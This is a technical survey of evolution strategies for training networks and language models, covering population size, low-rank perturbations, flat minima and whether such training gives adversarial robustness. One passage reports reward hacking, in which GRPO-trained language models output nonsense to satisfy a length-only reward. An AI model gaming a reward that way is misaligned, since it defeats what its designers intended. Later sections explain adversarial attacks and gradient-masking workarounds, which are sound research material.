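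The evolution strategy CMA-ES also learns which combinations of weights to perturb most. It stores them in a $d \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the number of weights, so a network with ten million weights would need $10^{14}$ entries. Versions for large networks instead use the same noise size in every direction.

The evolution strategies discussed here change only a network's weights, whereas other evolutionary methods change its architecture, meaning the number of layers or the way they connect.

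Two-point zeroth-order methods are much closer relatives. MeZO, which researchers use to fine-tune language models with little memory, draws one perturbation and steps along it by an amount proportional to:

$$\frac{F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon) - F(\theta-\sigma\epsilon)}{2\sigma}$$

This is an evolution strategy with a single mirrored pair and no normalisation. The practical difference is the population size, which Sarkar and colleagues found matters a great deal when training starts from random weights.

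### The dimension problem

Suppose the score is linear in the weights. A copy's score then depends only on how far its perturbation points along the gradient, and the rest of the perturbation is irrelevant. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate the typical size of the update in each direction:

$$\text{along the gradient: } \alpha \qquad\qquad \text{perpendicular to it: } \alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

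The useful part doesn't depend on $N$. The perpendicular part is an average of $N$ random vectors, which cancel each other more completely as $N$ grows. By Pythagoras, the squared cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient is therefore:

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{1}{1 + (d-1)/N} \approx \frac{N}{N+d}$$

With 30 copies and ten million weights, the squared cosine between the update and the gradient is 0.000003. The cosine is therefore 0.0017, so the update is 89.9 degrees away from the gradient and moves about 577 units perpendicular to it for every unit along it. The trainer would need ten million copies per update to raise the squared cosine to one half.

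On a linear score the sideways movement does no harm, but real scores curve. Dailey and colleagues model this with a matrix $Q$ that describes how sharply the score bends downwards in each direction. If the scores are free of noise and the perturbations are small, the expected gain from an update is roughly:

$$\alpha\|g\| - \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The penalty depends on this sum, not directly on the number of weights. If $\lambda$ is the curvature along the gradient and $D = \mathrm{tr}(Q)/\lambda$, then an evolution strategy with the best step size achieves a fraction $N/(N+D)$ of the gain from one exact gradient step. This fraction includes the increase in loss caused by $\lambda$.

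If the score curves equally in every direction, $D$ equals $d$ and the problem is as hard as the cosine suggests. But if the score is flat in nearly all directions, $D$ can be far smaller than $d$. For example, Salimans and colleagues point out that feeding a linear model two copies of every input doubles the number of weights but doesn't make the problem any harder. Whether a small population is enough therefore depends on the network and the task, and researchers mostly have to find out by experiment.

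### The 2017 results on games and robots

Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train small networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. It taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on one 18-core machine. Across 51 Atari games, it did better than A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on 23 and worse on 28. It used about three times as much game play as A3C and a similar amount of computation. On the robot tasks, it needed between 0.3 and 8 times as much simulated experience as another standard method to reach the same performance.

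The method was unreliable at first. In some games, the perturbed networks took the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores gave no information. A form of batch normalisation fixed this by making the networks more sensitive to their input early in training.

These results don't carry over directly to image classification. Reinforcement-learning methods can't differentiate through the game, so like evolution strategies, they have to estimate gradients from noisy trials. Salimans and colleagues point out that the noise in reinforcement-learning estimates grows with the length of the game, while an evolution strategy's does not. An image classifier's loss is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute the exact gradient for a batch in the time of about three forward passes. This makes backpropagation a much better alternative to an evolution strategy than reinforcement-learning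 methods are.

### Language models with 30 copies

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of seven language models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights each, using only 30 copies per update. To save memory, they stored the random seeds instead of the perturbations. They added the noise one layer at a time, scored the model, and subtracted the same noise. The models always chose their most likely next word, so differences in score came only from the weights.

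The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. The comparison was with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which sample answers from the model and make the successful ones more likely. All methods used the same number of puzzle evaluations:

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
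|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy outperformed the reinforcement-learning methods on all seven models using the same settings throughout, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model. However, Countdown may be an especially favourable task for the evolution strategy. Qiu and colleagues later added several mathematics benchmarks, on which they describe it only as competitive with strong reinforcement-learning baselines.

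They also tested for reward hacking, in which training raises the score in a way the designer didn't intend. They rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for giving answers as short as a reference answer, such as "Red" for a question about primary colours. The reward measured only length, so a short string of nonsense could score as well as a correct answer. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced such nonsense when there was little or no penalty for changing the model's behaviour. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did, even without a penalty, and they reached similar rewards. The evolution strategy's results were also more consistent over four runs, with a standard deviation in reward of at most 0.008, compared with at least 0.038 for GRPO.

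Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hacked solution scores well only at a precise setting of the weights, so the average score of nearby settings is low. They expect the same property to protect against adversarial attacks, but didn't test this. The evidence on reward hacking comes from one model and one simple reward, and a stronger penalty also stopped GRPO from hacking that reward.

### Low-rank perturbations

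Small populations also suit the hardware. A graphics processor is fast when it loads a matrix of weights once and applies it to many inputs. If every input goes to a different perturbed copy, the processor has to load a different matrix each time. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that it then does less than one arithmetic operation per byte loaded, whereas a modern processor needs about 300 to stay busy. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by running each of their 30 copies on hundreds of inputs.

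Sarkar and colleagues wanted much larger populations, so they changed the shape of the noise. Their method, EGGROLL, perturbs an $m \times n$ weight matrix $M$ by a product of two thin random matrices, $E = AB^\top/\sqrt{r}$, where $A$ has $r$ columns of length $m$ and $B$ has $r$ columns of length $n$. Usually $r = 1$. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, each perturbation then takes about 16,000 random numbers instead of 67 million. A layer with input $u$ computes:

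$$u\,(M + \sigma E)^\top = u M^\top + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}\,(uB)\,A^\top$$

The first term uses the same matrix for every copy, so the processor can calculate it for the whole population at once. The second term differs between copies but takes little computation. EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of an unperturbed model on the same hardware, about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies with large populations.

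Each perturbation covers only a narrow set of directions, but the update sums many perturbations, so it can change the matrix in any direction if the population is large enough. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the gap between the expected update and the ordinary one shrinks in proportion to $1/r$. In their experiments, $r = 1$ already worked well.

In fine-tuning, EGGROLL did better than GRPO on some models and about the same on others. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. A 4-billion-weight model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.0% to 41.4%, matching the figure another team had reported for reinforcement learning.

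EGGROLL also trained a language model from random weights using only whole numbers. The model, called EGG, has about 4.9 million weights, each between −127 and 127. It has no activation functions because limiting results to this range already makes the network non-linear. For each mirrored pair of copies, the trainer records only which did better. A weight then changes by one if the combined evidence for changing it passes a threshold.

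With a population of 1,048,576, EGG reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data. EGG used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison also favored EGG because the Transformer had a different architecture and was trained with plain gradient descent, without the refinements standard for language models. With a population of 2, the size MeZO uses, EGG did much worse.

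### Better networks from worse copies

Dailey and colleagues found that a network can improve without some of its perturbed copies scoring better than their parent, the unperturbed network, which Salimans and colleagues had thought crucial. They fine-tuned 7-billion-weight models on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 copies per update, and compared each copy with its parent. Early in training, a good share of the copies scored better than the parent. Later almost none did, but the parent kept improving. The same happened when they trained a 60,000-weight image classifier on MNIST from random weights, with 16 copies per update.

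The copies score badly because they are far from the parent. In Dailey and colleagues' model, curvature lowers a copy's score by $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ on average, but the update lowers the parent's score through curvature by only $\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\mathrm{tr}(Q)$. With their settings of $\sigma = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $N = 30$, the reduction from the update is 120 times smaller. With averaging, the update is about eleven times shorter than a perturbation, and the reduction is proportional to the square of the length.

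The scores still contain information because the penalty is nearly the same for every copy. With billions of weights, random perturbations differ in length by less than one part in 100,000, so normalising the scores removes most of the shared penalty and leaves the differences due to the gradient. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing 300 perturbations at several sizes. Those that scored relatively well at large sizes also tended to do so at small sizes, where some scored higher than the parent.

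When Dailey and colleagues used small perturbations, more copies beat the parent, but training made less progress. A language model's accuracy jumps up and down with tiny changes to its weights, and at small $\sigma$ these jumps obscure the differences that matter. At very large $\sigma$, uneven curvature also obscures them. The best size lies in between, where nearly all copies can be worse than the parent.

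Averaging also helps. Moving a short distance towards only the best of the 30 copies improved the model less than the full update did. On Sudoku, the gain per update stopped growing at around 30 copies, but Dailey and colleagues kept the step size fixed. More copies could still speed up training, because they would allow larger steps. At 30 copies, the update moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit forwards, but the language models evidently still improve.

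### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

These experiments used very different numbers of copies for the size of the network:

| Experiment | Starting point | Weights | Copies per update | Weights per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, language models | Pretrained | 0.5–8 billion | 30 | 17–270 million |
| Sarkar and colleagues, mathematics | Pretrained | 4 billion | 2,048 | 2 million |
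| Dailey and colleagues, MNIST | Random | 60,000 | 16 | 3,750 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, EGG | Random | 4.9 million | 1,048,576 | 5 |

A pretrained model already has most of the abilities a task needs, and fine-tuning may only have to adjust it in relatively few directions. Qiu and colleagues suggest this may be why 30 copies are enough, but they haven't confirmed it. A randomly initialised network has to learn everything from the scores. Earlier researchers trained an image network of about three million weights with an evolution strategy and came close to the results of ordinary gradient descent, but according to Qiu and colleagues, they used 10,000 or more copies.

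Adversarial training usually starts from random weights, so the fine-tuning results are a poor guide to how many copies it would need. The CIFAR-10 networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study had 6 million to 316 million weights. Training them with as many copies per weight as EGG used would take roughly 1.3 million to 68 million copies per update. The MNIST result suggests far fewer may be enough for an easy task. A trainer could also start with a classifier trained by backpropagation and use the evolution strategy only to make it robust, which would be closer to what has worked for language models.

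## Why would evolution strategies be expected to give robust models?

The main argument for expecting robust models from an evolution strategy is that it scores copies of a network with noise added to their weights, so it favours weights that still work when all of them change slightly. Such weights lie at a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly in most directions. A small change to a layer's input affects the layer much as a small change to its weights does, so a network that tolerates noisy weights might also tolerate altered images.

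Evolution strategies average a model's score over random changes to its weights, which is a fairly strong reason to expect robustness to weight noise. It is a much weaker reason to expect robustness to attacks on the input, because an attacker picks the worst change rather than a random one. A separate argument for robustness is that evolution strategies can use scores, and train models, that have no useful gradient.

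### Why averaging over weight noise favours flat minima

Let $L$ be the loss. For a small noise size $\sigma$, the loss of a noisy copy is approximately:

$$L(\theta + \sigma\epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \sigma\,\epsilon^\top \nabla L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\epsilon^\top H \epsilon$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The perturbations average to zero, so the middle term disappears from the average. In the last term, the product $\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$ averages to 1 when $i = j$ and to 0 otherwise, which leaves only the diagonal of $H$:

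$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\right] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If two settings of the weights have the same loss, the one with the smaller trace has the lower average loss over nearby weights, which is what an evolution strategy minimizes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, illustrate this with a loss that for two weights is $L = (yz-1)^2/2$. The loss is zero wherever $yz = 1$, and the trace of its Hessian there is $y^2 + z^2$. The trace is about 16 at $(4, 0.25)$ and 2 at $(1, 1)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise adds about 0.080 to the average loss at the first point and 0.010 at the second. Gradient descent that starts at $(4, 0.25)$ stays there because the gradient is zero, but a zeroth-order method drifts towards $(1, 1)$ at a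 rate proportional to $\sigma^2$. In a version with 200 weights, larger noise reduced the trace more but left a larger error in the loss.

Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) recounts how simulated organisms with high mutation rates evolved to withstand mutations instead of reaching the highest fitness.

### Do zeroth-order methods reach flat minima in practice?

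Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the two-point method, which scores one mirrored pair of copies per update, converges to the flattest minimum. They say the proof extends to other unbiased estimates of the same averaged gradient. The proof assumes that the loss is convex and that its first three derivatives change at a limited rate. A neural network's loss isn't convex, although the analysis also works inside a region where it is. The number of updates required grows with the fourth power of the number of weights, which is $10^{28}$ for ten million weights.

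Their experiments support the theorem where its assumptions hold. They trained two kinds of linear classifier with 10,000 weights, and the zeroth-order method reached about the same training loss and test accuracy as gradient descent, but with a smaller trace. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, on three text-classification tasks. Both methods reduced the trace, but gradient descent usually ended with a smaller trace, lower loss and higher test accuracy. They suspect that large learning rates push gradient descent towards flat minima too. If so, this tendency doesn't distinguish evolution strategies from ordinary training.

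The fine-tuning runs by Dailey and colleagues raise a similar doubt. Before training, the average score of 300 noisy copies hardly depended on the size of the noise. After 100 updates it fell as the noise grew, and after 500 it fell more steeply. The models became more sensitive to weight noise during training with an evolution strategy. This is partly because a model that fails most puzzles has little accuracy to lose, and a gradient-trained model might have become even more sensitive. Dailey and colleagues also used a noise size of 0.001, which made the preference for flatness weak because the factor $\sigma^2/2$ is 400 times smaller than with the noise size of 0.02 that Salimans and colleagues used for their walking robots.

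### Walking robots with noisy weights

The clearest evidence that evolution strategies find networks that tolerate weight noise comes from those robots. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, compared three ways of training a network of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk:

- an evolution strategy with noise of size 0.02;
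- a genetic algorithm, which makes the same kind of random changes but keeps the best-scoring networks instead of averaging;
- TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that follows gradients and doesn't perturb the weights.

The experiment used ten networks from each method, all with a reward of about 6,000. Each network was copied 1,000 times with noise of size 0.02 added to the weights, and each copy's reward was averaged over 100 walks. The robustness score was the median copy's reward divided by the original network's reward. The evolution strategy's networks scored significantly higher than those from either of the other two methods ($p < 0.01$).

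The genetic algorithm had trained with noise of size 0.00224, because larger changes too rarely preserved a network's performance. Even when tested with this smaller noise, its networks were less robust than the evolution strategy's. TRPO's networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's in both tests. Random changes during training are therefore not enough to make a network tolerate them. The evolution strategy's robustness seems to come from optimising the average score of the changed copies.

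However, the test used the same noise as the evolution strategy's training, much like testing a PGD-trained network with the PGD attack it was trained on. Lehman and colleagues speculate that networks trained with evolution strategies might also withstand other kinds of noise, but leave the question open.

Tolerance to noise can also reduce performance. In one two-dimensional example, the reward rises along a path that gets narrower. An evolution strategy with noise of 0.12 stopped early because too many copies fell off the path, while a method that followed the exact slope reached the end. In another, the reward is highest in a ring around a hole where it is zero. With noise of 0.16, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole, where most copies landed on the ring. The central weights, which people normally use as the final network, therefore had zero reward.

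### An input change as a weight change

The link between weights and inputs is exact for a single layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input. Then:

$$W(x+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)x$$

The equation holds because $x^\top x = \|x\|^2$, so the extra term contributes exactly $W\delta$. The equation is a special case of an identity that Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) use in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* to connect flat minima with performance on new data.

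In the earlier linear classifier example, the weights were $(2, -1)$ and the input was $(0.3, 0.2)$. PGD changed the input by $(-0.2, 0.2)$, which lowered the score from 0.4 to $-0.2$. Keeping the input and changing the weights by $(-1.385, -0.923)$ gives the same score. For photographs, the equivalent weight change is smaller. If the typical pixel value is 0.5, changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a perturbation about 6% as long as the image vector. The matching change to the first layer is at most about 6% of the layer's size, measured by how much the layer can stretch an input.

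A network that withstood every weight change of that size would also withstand every such attack. But a small trace only means that the loss is flat on average across weight changes, and the weight change that matches an attack is far from average. That change also differs for each image, whereas one random perturbation affects all images at once.

### The worst change and the average change

The earlier linear model with 3,072 inputs, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, shows how large the difference is. If every weight has size $w$ and each input changes by $\epsilon$, the worst change in the score and the standard deviation under random signs are:

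$$\text{worst change: } 3072\,\epsilon w \qquad\qquad \text{random signs: } \sqrt{3072}\,\epsilon w \approx 55\,\epsilon w$$

With the earlier values of $w = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.031$, these are 0.95 and 0.017. If the model classifies an image correctly with a margin of 0.1, random sign noise would cause an error only a few times in a billion, so training that averages over such noise would have almost no errors to correct. An attacker could cause an error by changing each pixel value by only about a tenth of $\epsilon$. Random noise would have to change every pixel value by about 1.7 to move the score as far as the attacker can, and the full range of pixel values is only 1.

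The same gap between random and worst-case changes exists for weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compared the two during PGD training of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Random changes had to be about as large as the weights to flatten the loss as much as worst-case changes of 0.5% did. Random changes of up to 30% hardly affected robust accuracy, but it began to fall at 60% or more because the network could no longer learn properly. These networks were trained by backpropagation, but an evolution strategy also averages the loss over random weight changes.

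### Why random noise on the input can give a guarantee

Random noise can protect against the worst change if a defender adds it to the input and lets the results vote. This method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of an image with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $s$ on every pixel value, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a share $p$ of the votes, above one half, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below the following radius can alter the result:

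$$r = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With $p = 84\%$, the radius is about $s$. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about $55s$, so it must again be about 55 times as large as the change it protects against.

An evolution strategy adds noise to the weights instead, and normally keeps a single network at the centre. A linear classifier shows why this matters. Let $m$ be the margin on an image $x$. The share of noisy copies that answer correctly is:

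$$\text{noise on the input: } \Phi\left(\frac{m}{s\,\|w\|_2}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{noise on the weights: } \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma\,\|x\|_2}\right)$$

An $\ell_2$ attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. Training with input noise penalises this quantity, but the effect of weight noise on the margin depends on the length of the image, which training can't change. Training can therefore make the classifier less sensitive to weight noise by multiplying all its weights by ten. This makes both the margin and the amount an attack can lower it ten times larger, so the same attacks still succeed.

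Weight noise also doesn't reveal a weakness that the training images never expose. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black, with a value of zero, so the weights on them don't affect the loss. An attacker who brightens the corners can still exploit those weights. Gradient descent without a weight penalty leaves them at their starting values, but an evolution strategy moves them at random because every update includes noise even in weights that don't affect the loss. With the step size of 0.02 and the 16 copies per update that Dailey and colleagues used on MNIST, such a weight would typically drift by about 0.16 in 1,000 updates.

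Flatness does give networks with several layers some protection. Noise in the second layer's weights does more damage when the first layer's output is large, so flatness favours smaller outputs, which can also make an attack less effective. But flatness is still an unreliable measure of robustness. In a network with ReLU units, one can multiply one layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing any output, so the adversarial examples stay the same, but the trace can change a lot. The two minima in the earlier example, $(4, 0.25)$ and $(1, 1)$, differ by this kind of rescaling. Petzka and colleagues avoid the problem with a measure of flatness that takes the size of the weights into account. They connect this measure to accuracy on new data if labels stay the same close to each example, but they don't connect it to accuracy under the worst change to an input.

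### Training for flatness with gradients

Sharpness-aware minimisation can be used to test directly whether flat minima help against attacks. For each update, it takes one gradient step of length $\rho$ on the weights to raise the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This resembles single-step adversarial training and takes a similar amount of computation, but it perturbs the weights and leaves the training images clean.

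Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with small budgets, a quarter of the usual $\ell_2$ budget and an eighth of the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 32/255 | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Adam optimiser | 93.9% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
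| Ordinary, gradient descent | 94.5% | 31.7% | 37.9% |
| Sharpness-aware, $\rho = 0.1$ | 95.4% | 43.6% | 46.2% |
| Sharpness-aware, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% | 56.4% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 84.1% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation made the networks more robust without lowering clean accuracy, which supports the idea that tolerance to weight changes partly carries over to input changes. Its gain of 20 points over gradient descent is substantial, but PGD training gained 48 to 53 points. On a wider network, sharpness-aware minimisation gained only 2.4 points under AutoAttack. Gradient descent was about 18 points more robust than Adam, so the choice of ordinary optimiser made nearly as much difference as sharpness-aware minimisation.

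Zhang, He and colleagues recommend sharpness-aware training when clean accuracy matters more than robustness, but light adversarial training is a strong competitor even then. On CIFAR-100, PGD training with a budget of only 1/255 reached 72.1% clean accuracy and 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Sharpness-aware training at $\rho = 0.5$ reached 77.8% and 30.1%, so its clean accuracy was less than six points higher, while its accuracy under AutoAttack was about half as high.

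Their theory also predicts a small effect. In a version of Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, sharpness-aware training increases the classifier's reliance on the strong feature relative to the weak ones by a factor of about $1 + \frac{2}{3}\rho^2$, which is an increase of less than 1% when $\rho = 0.1$. Adversarial training with a budget of half the weak features' mean doubles this relative reliance.

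An evolution strategy would probably gain less than these networks did, because sharpness-aware minimisation looks for the worst nearby weights and an evolution strategy averages over random ones. The two methods are closer when the batch contains a single image. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite a proof that sharpness-aware minimisation then also minimises the trace.

### Flatness on top of adversarial training

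Adversarial weight perturbation combines both kinds of attack. It first attacks the images with PGD, then changes each layer's weights by up to about 0.5% to raise the loss on those images. The trainer computes the update at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones. This takes about 8% longer than PGD training alone. Under AutoAttack, it raised the robust accuracy of a wide CIFAR-10 network from 52.60% to 54.04%. This gain of 1.44 points is smaller than the gain of about 3 points over TRADES mentioned earlier, but larger than the 0.5 points gained with a method that already used extra images.

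The larger benefit was a reduction in robust overfitting. In the 18-layer network, accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training rose from 44.44% to 54.73%, so training to the end no longer sacrificed much accuracy. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, likewise found that flatness decreases as PGD training overfits, and that more robust versions of adversarial training tend to end in flatter minima.

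All these results are about the flatness of the loss on attacked images, so they give no reason to expect robustness from an evolution strategy that scores only clean images. Even on attacked images, a flat loss isn't enough to ensure high robustness. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, stopping PGD training early gave the flattest loss of the existing methods compared but not the highest robustness, because the network still misclassified too many attacked training images.

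A network can also behave smoothly under a weak attack and still be vulnerable to a stronger one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, one with a PGD budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Their average losses followed similar curves during a 20-step attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%, respectively.

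That contrast is less surprising than it looks, because Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The result is still a reason not to judge robustness from the loss close to an image or to the current weights. The network that collapsed at the larger budget also had a much steadier input gradient from one attack step to the next. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for that network and 0.198 for the more robust one.

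### Scores and models without useful gradients

Another argument for evolution strategies, independent of flatness, is that they can optimise robust accuracy directly. Robust accuracy depends on the number of images classified correctly under attack, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and gradient training minimises cross-entropy instead. Suppose that under attack, one image has a margin of $-5$ and another has a margin of $-0.1$. The logistic loss has an almost twice as large gradient with respect to the first margin, even though a small improvement would correct only the second image. An evolution strategy that scores the number of correct answers gets its signal from images that some noisy copies of the model classify correctly and others don't, which are the images close to the decision boundary.

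The score can come from any procedure that returns a number. Dailey and colleagues grade a language model's finished puzzle answers, which are text and so have no gradient with respect to the weights. A trainer could also use the result of a black-box attack, or a person's judgement of whether the model behaved well.

Large enough noise also lets the search cross regions where the score is constant. In another two-dimensional example by Lehman and colleagues, a strip with zero reward separates the starting point from a better region. An evolution strategy with noise of 0.18 crossed the strip because some copies landed on the far side, but with smaller noise it did not. A search that followed the slope with momentum, which keeps it moving in its previous direction, also crossed the strip. However, when there was nothing better beyond the zero-reward area, the search with momentum still ran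 into it, while the evolution strategy stayed where it was.

The model itself can also contain steps without a useful gradient, such as rounding pixels to black or white. Gradient training can often handle these too by using a smooth approximation of the step during backpropagation, and an attacker can use the same approximation.

When copies are scored by counting correct answers, many with small perturbations will have the same score, because accuracy on a batch of 1,000 images changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points. The trainer then needs larger noise or more images per copy. An image that every copy gets right also gives no signal, even if an attacker could easily change the answer.

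A better optimiser of clean accuracy does not help if clean accuracy is the wrong goal. In Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, the classifier with the best clean accuracy relies on thousands of weak features and fails almost completely under attack. An evolution strategy that maximised clean accuracy would find that same classifier. To find a robust classifier instead, it would have to score its perturbed copies of the model on attacked inputs.

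## Does training without gradients deprive an attacker of gradients?

An evolution strategy trains a network without computing gradients, but an attacker who has the weights can still use gradient attacks such as PGD against it. The training method only determines the values of the weights. The trained network is still a sequence of matrix multiplications and simple functions such as ReLU, so the attacker can run backpropagation through it to get the input gradient.

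The attacker loses the exact gradient only if the model contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. An evolution strategy can train such a model, but the attacker can replace the step with a smooth approximation or estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini said, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." He was describing models trained by gradient descent, but the rule probably holds for evolution strategies too, because an attacker can run the same kind of search on the input, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the weights.

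A subtler argument is that an evolution strategy might find weights whose input gradients exist but mislead the attacker. Other methods have produced such networks, which seemed robust until someone attacked them in a different way.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. A network can learn to do this during training, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable. They distinguish three kinds, and found a way round each:

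| Kind of gradient | Cause | Attacker's remedy | Example | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no derivative, or a wrong one | Approximate the derivative | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% → 30% |
| Stochastic | Random choices when the model runs | Average the gradient over many random draws | Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% → 0.0% |
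| Vanishing or exploding | A very long chain of computation | Rewrite or approximate the chain | PixelDefend, which cleans up the image first, CIFAR-10 | 46% → 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding jumps from one pattern to the next, so its derivative is zero or doesn't exist. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding in the forward pass but used the slope of a smooth ramp in the backward pass. They call the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A network that used the encoding without adversarial training fell from 50% accuracy to 0% under this attack. With adversarial training, the network kept 30%, less than PGD training achieves without the encoding.

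"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, leaving that one with 55% accuracy on MNIST. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps. The longer attack can correct its course after each step, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
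- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the gradients must be leading the white-box attack astray.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images. Such an attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else, so every failure is a failure of the search.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Random changes are normally much weaker than chosen ones, even with 100,000 or more tries per image.
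- A much larger budget hardly increases the attack's success. It includes every change that the smaller budget allowed, plus many that do more damage.

A network can avoid all five signs and still have masked gradients. But the signs are easy to check, and some published defences fail obvious checks. In his talk, Carlini described a defence from a top security conference whose accuracy rose when its authors attacked it. He changed one character in the code so that the attack lowered the loss instead of raising it, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%, compared with 92% on clean images.

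### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of whether an unusual training method can hinder gradient attacks. It trains a classifier by reinforcement learning. The network picks a class at random according to its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to make rewarded guesses more likely. Half of the time, the network guesses uniformly at random to encourage exploration.

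This is reinforcement learning with gradients, not an evolution strategy, because the network still learns by backpropagation. With ten classes, it guesses the true class with probability $0.05 + 0.5\,p_y$, where $p_y$ is its own probability for that class. The average update is therefore the cross-entropy update multiplied by $0.05 + 0.5\,p_y$, and individual updates vary randomly around this average. An image that the network gets badly wrong has about a tenth of the weight of one it confidently gets right.

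Zou and colleagues trained networks with six layers on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training:

| Test | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, adversarial | Reinforcement learning, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.74% | 88.50% | 90.11% | 87.63% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
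| Examples built on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
| AutoAttack, first attack | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| AutoAttack, last attack | 11.60% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

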